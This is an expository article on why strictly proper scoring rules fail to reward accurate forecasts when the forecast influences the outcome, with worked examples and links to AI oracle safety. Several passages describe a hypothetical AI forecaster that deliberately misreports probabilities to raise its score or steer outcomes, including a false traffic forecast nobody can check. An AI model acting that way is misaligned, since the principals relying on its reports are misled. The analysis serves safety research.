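# Why no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees accurate forecasts when the forecast changes the outcome

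## Scoring rules, and forecasts that change what they predict

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. The forecaster, a person or an AI system, reports the probability of an event, and the formula computes a score from that report and whether the event happened. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can maximize its expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists have graded forecasts with such rules for decades, and developers train large language models on a loss that is one of these rules with its sign reversed.

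The guarantee holds only when the report has no effect on the event, as with a forecast of rain. A newspaper that forecasts a bank run may prompt its readers to withdraw their money, so a probability that was right before publication can be wrong after it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that in such cases the report with the highest expected score under a strictly proper rule is generally not accurate once it has been made, and that every strictly proper rule has this defect for some ways in which a forecast can influence events.

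### Paying for an honest probability

The computer scientist John McCarthy posed the payment problem in 1956 as one of hiring a weatherman. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the client pays the weatherman according to the probabilities he assigned and the weather that followed. The client must first find a payment scheme that induces the weatherman to give his actual probabilities. The client is the principal, meaning whoever chooses the scoring rule and wants accurate reports.

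A forecaster believes the probability of rain is q and reports p. The outcome y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The quadratic rule, a version of the score that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, assigns 1 − (p − y)². If q is 0.7, a report of 0.7 scores 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it does not, which averages 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Raising the report to 0.8 increases the score to 0.96 if it rains but reduces it to 0.36 if it does not, for an average of 0.78. Lowering the report to 0.6 also gives an average of 0.78.

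The logarithmic rule, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, gives a score of ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Scores are never positive, and a forecaster who declares an event certain and is wrong scores negative infinity. The two rules compare as follows for a forecaster who believes the event has a probability of 0.7.

| Report | Quadratic, if it rains | Quadratic, if it stays dry | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
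|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 | −0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | −0.611 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 | −0.639 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.765 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | −∞ |

The same result holds for any probability, not just 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². Only the last term depends on the report p, and it is zero when p = q, so the expected score is highest there.

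Some natural-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the principal pays p if it rains and 1 − p if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 expects 0.3 + 0.4p, and does best by reporting p = 1. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) reject the counterpart of this rule for continuous quantities on the same ground, despite its intuitive appeal. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of report p when the true probability is q. They call a rule proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only at p = q. A flat payment of one dollar whatever happens is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives the forecaster no reason to report q.

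### The curve behind every strictly proper rule

All strictly proper scoring rules share a form that the later arguments about forecasts that influence the outcome depend on. For a fixed report p, the expected score is q times the score if it rains plus 1 − q times the score if it doesn't, where q is the true probability of rain. The graph of expected score against q is therefore a straight line. Each report the forecaster can choose corresponds to one of these lines, and the forecaster's expected score is the height of the chosen line at the probability it believes.

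Strict propriety requires that at each q the highest line be the one that belongs to the report q. Trace those greatest heights and call the curve G, so that G(q) = S(q, q), the expected score when the forecaster reports q and q is true. This is the honest-score curve. Because it runs along the top of a family of straight lines it bends upwards; that is, it is strictly convex. The line for report p touches the curve at p and lies below it everywhere else. If g(p) is the slope of the curve at p, the line is

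S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

Conversely, any strictly convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1 gives a strictly proper rule if the forecaster is scored according to the tangent at its report. At a kink, where the curve has no single tangent, any line that touches it there from below will do. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the result from McCarthy's 1956 characterisation for finitely many outcomes to the complete version that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007. Many writers name it after Leonard Savage, who built a theory of subjective probability on such rules in 1971.

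For the two rules in the table above, the curve, its slope and its curvature are:

| Rule | G(p) | g(p) | g′(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 − p(1 − p) | 2p − 1 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(p(1 − p)) |

At p = 0.7, the quadratic curve has height 0.79 and slope 0.4. The tangent at that point has height 0.91 at q = 1 and 0.51 at q = 0, which are the two payments for a report of 0.7.

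Putting q = 1 and then q = 0 into the formula and subtracting gives g(p) = S(p, 1) − S(p, 0). The slope is therefore the forecaster's stake in the event, meaning how much higher its score is if the event happens than if it does not. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports a 0.7 chance of rain scores 0.4 more if it rains than if it stays dry. With a report of 0.3 it scores 0.4 less, and only a report of 0.5 leaves it indifferent. If the report differs from the forecaster's belief by a small amount d, the expected score falls by about ½g′d², where g′ is the curvature. For an error of 0.1 around 0.7, that loss is 0.01 under the quadratic rule and roughly 0.024 under the logarithmic one, in line with the expected scores above.

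The formula has the same form with more than two outcomes, except that p and q become lists of probabilities, g becomes the gradient of G, and g′ becomes the matrix of G's second derivatives.

Paying forecasters by their score gives them a stake in the outcome. This does no harm when they can't affect the outcome, as with the weather. When they can, the payment meant to keep their forecasts honest also gives them a reason to change the outcome.

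### The assumption that nobody can influence the event

McCarthy listed among his assumptions that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote this in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and observe that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption without mentioning it.

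Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that forecasting the economy was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. His reason, as summarised in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), was that a forecast published with enough authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome. Morgenstern thought this distinguished forecasting social events from forecasting natural ones.

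In a 1954 reply, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't affect the outcome. Herbert Simon wrote in the same year about election forecasts, which can draw voters to the expected winner or to the underdog. All three argued that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without jumps. They were asking whether an accurate public forecast exists, which is a separate question from how to pay someone to give it.

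AI safety researchers came to the problem through proposals for an oracle, an AI system that answers questions and does not pursue goals in the world. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, gave the example of an oracle whose prediction that a stock will rise leads investors to bid up the price. Researchers still propose such systems. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a design whose training never uses the effects of an answer as a reward. An earlier presentation of the approach, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), warns that even a purely predictive system may in effect get to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies.

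A trained system might take its own influence into account even though ordinary training does not calculate how a prediction changes the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists some ways this could happen. A model might search through candidate predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers might train many models and keep those that score well, or market competition might select them instead. These are possibilities rather than observations, but they make it worth knowing what a forecaster would do if it maximised its score with full knowledge of its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues study such a forecaster.

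### The influence function

A function f describes how the forecast influences the event. If the forecaster reports p, the probability of the event becomes f(p). When the report has no effect, f is constant and the classical theory applies. If the forecaster is uncertain about other factors that affect the event, f averages over them.

Their example is the bank run. A newspaper publishes an AI system's probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to take out their money. Suppose

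f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Publishing a forecast of 0.3 reassures people, and the probability of a run settles at about 0.25. Publishing a forecast of 0.75 alarms them, and the probability settles at about 0.77. The probability after publication equals the published forecast at exactly three values, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

A forecast is performative if it changes the probabilities of the outcomes it predicts. A report p is accurate if f(p) = p, so the forecaster still believes it after making it. Such a report is a fixed point of f, and some writers call it self-consistent. The bank run has three fixed points.

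A best-scoring report maximises S(p, f(p)), the expected score including the report's effect on the outcome. In terms of the curve, this is G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p). The report affects the score both as the statement on which the principal pays and as a cause of the outcome.

A report p is stable if, once it has had its effect and the resulting probability f(p) is held fixed, no other report would score better against that fixed value. A report of 0.75 on the bank is not stable, because it leads to a probability of 0.77, and the best report against a fixed 0.77 is 0.77. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report against a fixed f(p) is always f(p) itself, so a report is stable exactly when it is accurate. However, the report that scores best when its effect on the outcome is counted may not be accurate.

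The literature calls best-scoring and stable reports "performatively optimal" and "performatively stable", terms from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which brought the subject into machine learning. The paper's setting is broader. A predictive model with parameters θ replaces the single reported probability, and a "distribution map" D(θ), which gives the data that result from deploying that model, replaces f. In one of the paper's examples, a bank judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. An optimal model has the lowest average loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. A stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model.

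Stable and optimal models can differ even for a biased coin whose bias responds to the prediction. With a baseline bias of 0.1 towards heads and a response strength of 0.2, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.625, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 0.667, but the resulting probability of heads is 0.633.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the difference by splitting good performance into learning, which means fitting the data as they are, and steering, which means shifting the data towards something easier to predict. Machine learning researchers usually take the loss function as given and try to make the loss small. By contrast, a principal who wants to know the probability of a bank run chooses the scoring rule herself, and a high score is useful to her only as a means to an accurate report. Oesterheld and colleagues also assume that the forecaster knows f and the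 principal does not. If she knew f, she could work out f(p) herself from any report p.

The inaccuracy of a report is the distance between p and f(p), which can differ from the report's distance to the nearest accurate forecast. In the bank-run example, a report of 0.3 is inaccurate by only 0.054, but the nearest accurate forecast is 0.2 away. The Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how much f(p) changes per unit change in p. For the bank run, L is about 1.25, the slope of f near p = 0.53, where readers react most strongly.

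With two outcomes, errors here are differences in probability. Oesterheld and colleagues instead measure the straight-line distance between the pairs (p, 1 − p) and (f(p), 1 − f(p)), so their two-outcome error figures are √2 times as large. For example, an error of 0.10 here is 0.141 in theirs. The constant L is the same either way because the factor cancels. Their quadratic rule is twice the one above, minus 1, which doesn't change any incentives.

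### Accuracy as the standard of honesty

An honest forecaster ordinarily reports what it believes. When the report changes that belief, honesty could mean reporting either what the forecaster would believe if the report stayed secret or what it believes once the report is out. Oesterheld and colleagues choose the second for a practical reason. A reader can act on a report p if it equals f(p), the forecaster's belief once p is out. If the two can be far apart, the true probability may be much higher or much lower than p, and the reader can conclude nothing useful from it.

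In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, and the cases do not rise. The forecast was clearly useful and may have correctly described what would have happened without it, but it was wrong about how many cases to expect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) takes the objection to the secret-report standard further. It argues that anyone who has read the answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false, so the answer describes a world the reader is not in. That seems right for a reader who wants to know what will now happen. A government deciding whether to act may have more use for an estimate of what would happen if it received no forecast, and it would do better to ask for that explicitly.

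A report counts as accurate here if it matches what the forecaster expects. An ignorant forecaster's accurate report can still be far from the facts, so Oesterheld and colleagues assume a capable forecaster. For AI systems, they also explicitly assume that the system has beliefs to compare its reports with.

Even a capable forecaster's accurate forecast can lead to a bad result. Published forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate for the bank, and both have an expected score of 0.91 under the quadratic rule. But the bank very probably survives after one and very probably fails after the other, partly because of the forecast. Heitzig describes a similar case in which a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Any of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would become accurate once announced. Whichever the oracle gives, it makes a decision about her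 company on grounds she did not provide in her question.

An accurate forecast can still be uninformative. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) considers predictors that cover many people at once and requires them to be calibrated, which means that among the cases given a probability of 30 per cent, the event happens 30 per cent of the time. Such predictors always exist and are often easy to find, even when the predictions influence the outcomes. But a predictor can meet the strictest form of this condition and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, with a squared error as large as that of the worst model in the comparison class. The quadratic curve helps show how this can happen. An accurate forecast of 0.5 sits at the curve's lowest point, with an expected score of 0.75. If a different announcement would have made the event either nearly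 certain or nearly impossible, the public has received an accurate forecast of 0.5 when it could have had an accurate one near 0 or 1. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the other announcement would have caused the event or prevented it.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept these limits. They write that a very capable oracle would ideally not consider how to influence the world at all or, failing that, would choose accurate forecasts with good consequences over accurate forecasts with bad ones. They still think it is important to know when a rule rewards accuracy, because a principal who could rely on accurate reports could ask only questions for which just one accurate forecast exists and its consequences are acceptable.

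## Checking whether an accurate forecast exists

A principal who wants to ask only questions with a single accurate forecast must first find out how many accurate forecasts each question has. A report p is accurate exactly when f(p) = p, so the number depends on the influence function f and not on the scoring rule. On a graph of f, with the report on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, the accurate forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal.

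For an event that either happens or doesn't, at least one accurate forecast exists if f is continuous, meaning that the probability never jumps when the report changes slightly. To see why, take the difference f(p) − p. At p = 0 it equals f(0), which is a probability and therefore at least 0. At p = 1 it equals f(1) − 1, which is at most 0. Since the difference is continuous, it must be zero at some p from 0 to 1, and reporting that p is accurate.

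For the bank run, the difference is

f(p) − p = −1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The difference f(p) − p is 0.081 at p = 0 and −0.054 at p = 1, and it is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecaster that can calculate f(p) for any p could find one of these points by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. A report of 0.5 would lead to a probability of 0.476, which is lower, so an accurate forecast lies between 0 and 0.5. Reports of 0.25 and 0.125 would also be too high, and 0.0625 would be too low. Seven such trials narrow the range to less than 0.01. The forecaster does these calculations privately and publishes only the result. The search finds 0.1 but misses 0.6 and 0.9.

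The three accurate forecasts differ in how much a small error in the newspaper's number changes the outcome, which depends on the slope of f at each forecast.

| Accurate forecast | Slope of f there | Forecast published 0.01 too high | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.104 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.61 | 0.612 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.906 |

If the newspaper publishes a number close to the accurate forecast of 0.1 or 0.9, the resulting probability is even closer to that forecast, but if it publishes a number close to 0.6, the resulting probability is further from 0.6. Suppose the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the probability that the last one had produced. Its forecast would drift up to 0.9 if it started at 0.61, and down to 0.1 if it started at 0.59.

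### More than two outcomes

With n outcomes, a report is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. For three outcomes, the possible reports fill a triangle, and there is no longer a single difference whose sign can change. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function that maps a closed, bounded, convex set in finitely many dimensions into itself has at least one fixed point. The possible reports form such a set for any number of outcomes, so if f is continuous, an accurate forecast exists.

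The theorem does not establish how many accurate forecasts there are or provide a method for finding one. Suppose that in a race between three candidates, publishing the forecast (a, b, c) makes the actual probabilities (c, a, b). The only accurate forecast gives each candidate one third. A forecaster that starts at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and repeatedly replaces its forecast with the resulting probabilities moves to (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), then to (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), and then back to its starting forecast.

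Even when an accurate forecast exists, a forecaster may have no reason to report it. The bank run example has three accurate forecasts, but the report that scores best under the quadratic rule is not one of them.

### When there is exactly one

Banach's fixed-point theorem makes a stronger assumption about f and guarantees exactly one fixed point. It assumes that the Lipschitz constant L is below 1, so changing the report always changes the resulting probabilities by a smaller amount. If p and q were both fixed points, the distance between f(p) and f(q) would equal the distance between p and q. But it can be at most L times that distance, so p and q must be the same.

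Repeatedly replacing the report p with f(p) also leads to the accurate forecast. Each round multiplies the distance to that forecast by at most L, so k rounds multiply it by at most Lᵏ. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, a first report of 0.2 leads to 0.4, then 0.5, 0.55 and 0.575, approaching 0.6. Seven rounds bring any starting report to within 0.01 of the accurate forecast when L = 0.5, but it can take 44 when L = 0.9.

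The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Between two accurate forecasts, f must rise by exactly as much as the report does. So for an event with two outcomes and a smooth f, there can be several accurate forecasts only if the slope of f reaches 1 somewhere, as it does in the bank run, where L is about 1.25. If a higher forecast makes the event less likely, as with a traffic forecast that sends drivers to other roads, a continuous f has exactly one accurate forecast no matter how strongly people react. Repeatedly correcting the forecast may still not lead to it. With f(p) = 1 − p, the accurate forecast is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.2 keeps alternating between 0.2 and 0.8.

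Companies that regularly retrain a predictive model on the data produced by its last version are doing the same kind of iteration. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β how much the gradient of the loss changes with the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. This ratio corresponds to L for a single forecast.

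### The fixed-point arguments of 1954

Morgenstern doubted economic forecasting partly because he imagined this kind of correction continuing without end. A forecaster publishes a forecast adjusted for the public's reaction, the public reacts to that forecast too, and the forecaster is wrong again. Grunberg and Modigliani looked for the fixed point directly in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954).

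*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes Grunberg and Modigliani's model of the market for a typical commodity. A published price prediction P affects the price that suppliers expect, which affects the market price p, so p = R(P). If R is continuous and bounded, some prediction P* is accurate when published, meaning that R(P*) = P*. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is having a correct theory, which private predictions also require.

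In 1963 Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a correct public prediction is possible when the series of corrections converges. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood what they proved. A forecaster who knows R can publish P* without publishing any false predictions first. The bank-run forecast of 0.6 is accurate, but repeated correction starting from any other forecast nearby would never reach it.

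Simon's 1954 paper on election forecasts included a graphical argument that an accurate forecast exists if the result varies continuously with the published forecast. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, the results form an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. This line must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the result, so at least one published forecast would come true.

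Suppose a candidate would win 52 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 adds 0.4 points to the candidate's share because some people like to back a winner. Publishing 52 would produce a result of 52.8, so the accurate forecast is 53.3, which takes its own effect into account. If each point above 50 instead reduced the candidate's share by 0.4 points because voters rallied to the underdog, the accurate forecast would be 51.4.

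A pollster can find these numbers only by knowing how strongly voters respond to the forecast. If only half as many voters respond, the accurate forecast in the bandwagon case is 52.5, and publishing 53.3 would produce a result of 52.7. Palacio-Vera makes this point about the commodity market, where P* varies with how much suppliers believe the prediction. Forecasters might never learn the right value even though it exists. He also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension to agricultural prices that move in cycles. Under suitable stability conditions, the price settles if the public prediction is perfect but never reaches equilibrium if the prediction is even partly wrong.

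How much this ignorance matters depends on how people respond to one another. In Palacio-Vera's own model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding traffic, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. People revise their expectations after each error. With enough hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, the obstacle is credibility, because a public prediction can come true when everyone believes the forecaster completely, even if no correct private one is possible.

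### Objections to continuity

The 1954 arguments assume that voters and markets respond to a forecast without jumps, and critics have challenged that assumption on several grounds. In a 1998 letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, John D. Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. He wanted to explain why Simon's result seemed to contradict theorems by Karl Popper and Donald MacKay that rule out predictions of this kind.

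Barrow is right that there may be no correct forecast of the exact number of votes. For example, a forecast of 50 votes might produce 51, a forecast of 51 might produce 50, and every other forecast might also be wrong. But the forecasts of 50 and 51 are each off by only one vote. When many people each change their decision at a different forecast value, the total changes in small steps, so some forecast will come close. The objection has less force against probability forecasts, because the probability that a person votes can vary continuously even though the vote itself cannot.

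Richard Henshel (1995) criticized the theorem on social-psychological grounds in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, count him among those who think that continuous reactions are socially unrealistic and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. Simon returned to the subject in the same journal two years after Henshel's paper, in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*.

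In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied economies in which people trade under uncertainty. He showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Polakow and colleagues object mainly to what economists later built on the 1954 proofs. The proofs showed only that a prediction can influence the outcome and still be correct. John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations holds that people's expectations match the predictions of the relevant economic theory. It went further than the proofs by assuming that a prediction's influence has no effect. Modigliani and Simon both disliked Muth's theory.

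### When the response jumps

A single decision-maker with a fixed threshold is a harder case than a crowd. Boeken and colleagues imagine a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 1/2, and otherwise does nothing. In this simplified world, distancing always prevents a large outbreak and doing nothing always leads to one. The influence function is

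f(p) = 1 if p ≤ 1/2, and f(p) = 0 if p > 1/2.

Every forecast is off by at least 0.5, because the curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it. A report of 0.5 makes a large outbreak certain, and a report of 0.51 rules one out.

If a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, an accurate forecast exists even when f is discontinuous. Suppose depositors all panic once the forecast probability of a bank run reaches 0.5, so that the actual probability is 0.1 for any forecast below 0.5 and 0.9 for any other. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are then both accurate. For an event with two outcomes, only a downward jump in f can rule out an accurate forecast, as when a warning triggers measures that prevent the harm.

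Uncertainty about the threshold can restore an accurate forecast. If the forecaster thinks the government's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability it assigns to a large outbreak falls steadily from 1 to 0 as its report rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A report of 0.5 is then accurate, because the forecaster thinks the government is as likely to act as not. But an official who knows the threshold also knows whether the government will act, so she would consider a forecast of 0.5 far off.

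A forecaster can also achieve calibration by choosing its reports partly at random. Perdomo's proof shows that this works even if outcomes respond discontinuously to the forecast and the forecaster does not know how they respond. The proof adapts an algorithm that makes predictions one after another and learns from each outcome. With suitable algorithms, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

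Calibration of this kind is weaker than accuracy. In the epidemic example, a forecaster could toss a fair coin and report either 0.50 or 0.51. A large outbreak would follow half the time, which almost matches the average report of 0.505. Any check that treats 0.50 and 0.51 as practically equal would show little error. But a reader who saw the 0.51 and knew the government's rule would know that no large outbreak was coming.

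### Forecasting the outcome for each response

Boeken and colleagues recommend asking the forecaster for two probabilities of a large outbreak instead of one, the first if the government imposes distancing and the second if it does not. In their example, the correct probabilities are 0 with distancing and 1 without. The government compares them and imposes distancing, and both remain correct.

Forecasts of this type are already common. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates future temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* calls such estimates projections and distinguishes them from forecasts, which make a specific prediction about what will happen.

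The method works when the response screens off the forecast from the outcome, meaning that once the response is known, the forecast carries no further information about what will happen. Boeken and colleagues consider a principal who knows only which variables can affect which others, and not how. They prove that there is always exactly one correct conditional forecast if this condition holds, and that if it fails, some mechanism consistent with her knowledge has no correct conditional forecast, although other mechanisms may have one.

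The condition can fail because the forecast affects the outcome by a second route. People who read about a coming epidemic may stay at home whatever the government does. The forecaster can then add the public's behaviour to the list of responses and give a probability for each combination, but the list grows quickly, and modellers may miss some responses. *Performative paternalism* gives the example of people complying with distancing rules more closely as conditions worsen, in ways that the modellers had not expected.

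It can also fail because something else affects both the response and the outcome. Suppose the government imposes distancing after a high forecast, and also whenever hospitals privately warn of trouble, which they do a fifth of the time. With distancing in place, the chance of many cases is 0.5 if there was a warning and 0.1 if there wasn't. After a low forecast, the government imposes distancing only if hospitals gave a warning, so the chance of many cases given distancing is 0.5. After a high forecast, it always imposes distancing, so the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The correct probability of many cases given distancing therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast has no direct effect on the epidemic.

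Even when the condition holds, the conditional forecasts do not include the probability of each response, so a reader who wants the overall chance of a large outbreak has to estimate how the government will respond to them. Nobody can check the forecast for a response that the government did not choose, which complicates paying for it. For cases where a single unconditional forecast is essential, Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid-19 forecasters looked only a short time ahead, so that new public health measures would have little effect on the outcome.

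## Working out which report scores best

The report that scores best depends on both the scoring rule and the influence function f. For an event with two outcomes, a short calculation gives a condition that the best-scoring report must meet.

### The condition for a best-scoring report

The expected score, including the report's effect on the event, is G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p), where G is the honest-score curve and g is its slope. Suppose g and f are both smooth. Differentiating G gives g(p), and differentiating the product gives g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)(f′(p) − 1). The terms g(p) and −g(p) cancel, so the rate at which the score changes with the report is

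g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

At a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 this rate must be zero, which means that

p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p)/g′(p).

The left-hand side is the error in the report, positive if the report is too high and negative if it is too low.

The term g′(p)(f(p) − p) is the gain from accuracy. If the event is more likely than reported, raising the report improves the score, and does so faster where the curve G bends more sharply. For a forecaster with no influence on the outcome, this is the only term, and it is zero only when the report is accurate.

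The term f′(p)g(p) is the gain from changing the event's probability, where f′(p) measures how much a slightly higher report raises that probability and g(p) is the forecaster's stake in the event. A forecaster with a positive stake gains whenever the event becomes more likely, whether or not its report is accurate.

The forecaster can usually score better by moving slightly away from an accurate report. The loss from a small error grows with the square of the error, while the benefit of moving the event grows in proportion to the error, so the benefit is larger when the error is small enough. An accurate report strictly between 0 and 1 can score best only if f′(p) = 0, so that small changes in the report have no effect on the event, or g(p) = 0, so that the forecaster has no stake in whether the event happens. Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, the stake is zero only at a report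 of 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this condition for any number of outcomes and use it to show that best-scoring reports are accurate only by coincidence.

The best report may not meet the condition if it is 0 or 1, the lowest and highest reports allowed. A report of 1 can be best if the score is still rising there, and a report of 0 can be best if the score falls as the report rises from 0. The condition can also hold at the worst report in a range, so a forecaster has to compare the scores of 0, 1 and every report that meets the condition.

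### Accuracy against predictability

Under the quadratic rule, g(p) = 2p − 1 and g′(p) = 2, so the condition becomes p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5). The reason for the error is easier to see in the expected score itself:

expected score = 1 − (p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The forecaster's expected loss is the square of its error plus f(p)(1 − f(p)), the variance of the outcome. The variance is 0.25 when the event has a 50% chance of happening and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster with no influence over the outcome can only reduce its error, but one with influence can also make the outcome more predictable, and will accept some error to do so.

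Boeken and colleagues give the same decomposition for proper rules in general. The expected score is G(f(p)), the expected score of an accurate report of the resulting probability, minus a penalty for the difference between p and f(p). They note that accurate forecasts usually score higher when the outcome is easier to predict. For example, if traffic jams on one road are hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there, which sends all the drivers to another road where traffic is more regular. The forecaster then scores well on the second road, and nobody can check the false forecast for the first.

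Consider an event for which 0.7 is the accurate forecast, and suppose that each increase of 0.1 in the report raises the event's probability by 0.02:

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7).

The condition is then 0.8(p − 0.7) = 0.2(p − 0.5), which gives p = 0.767.

| Report | Resulting probability | Squared error | Variance of the outcome | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.680 | 0.0064 | 0.2176 | 0.7760 |
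| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.7900 |
| 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.7927 |
| 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.0064 | 0.2016 | 0.7920 |
| 0.9 | 0.740 | 0.0256 | 0.1924 | 0.7820 |
| 1.0 | 0.760 | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.7600 |

If the forecaster reports 0.767 instead of 0.7, it loses 0.0028 through error and gains 0.0055 through lower variance. Its score rises from 0.790 to 0.793, or about a third of one per cent, but the principal receives a report that is more than five percentage points too high. The gain is small compared with the error because the score changes very little near its peak.

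The biased coin that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe gives the same two figures, 0.7 and 0.767, if its baseline bias is 0.16 instead of 0.1.

If a higher forecast makes the event less likely, the error has the opposite sign. With f(p) = 0.7 − 0.2(p − 0.7), the best report is 0.671 and the resulting probability is 0.706. The forecaster now understates the probability, again because doing so makes an already likely event slightly more likely.

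Under the logarithmic rule, the condition is p − f(p) = f′(p) × p(1 − p) × ln(p/(1 − p)). In the original example, where the slope of f is 0.2, the best report is about 0.752 and leads to a probability of 0.710. The error is 0.041, compared with 0.053 under the quadratic rule.

### When the influence is stronger

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, worked out the best report under the quadratic rule for every influence function of this straight-line kind. Let q be the accurate forecast and α the slope of f. Without the audits that Chan also considers, the best report for a slope below 0.5 is

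q + α(2q − 1)/(2 − 4α),

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the possible range. With q = 0.7 and α = 0.2, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.08/1.2, which is again 0.767.

The denominator shrinks as α approaches 0.5, so the distortion grows quickly. With α = 0.4 and q = 0.7, the formula gives 1.1, which is above the maximum, so the forecaster reports 1. The event then has a probability of 0.82. The forecaster's expected score is also 0.82, because a report of 1 scores 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The accurate report has an expected score of only 0.79.

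| Slope of f | Best-scoring report | Resulting probability | Inaccuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.790 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.053 | 0.793 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.745 | 0.105 | 0.799 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.880 | 0.120 | 0.880 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.940 | 0.060 | 0.940 |

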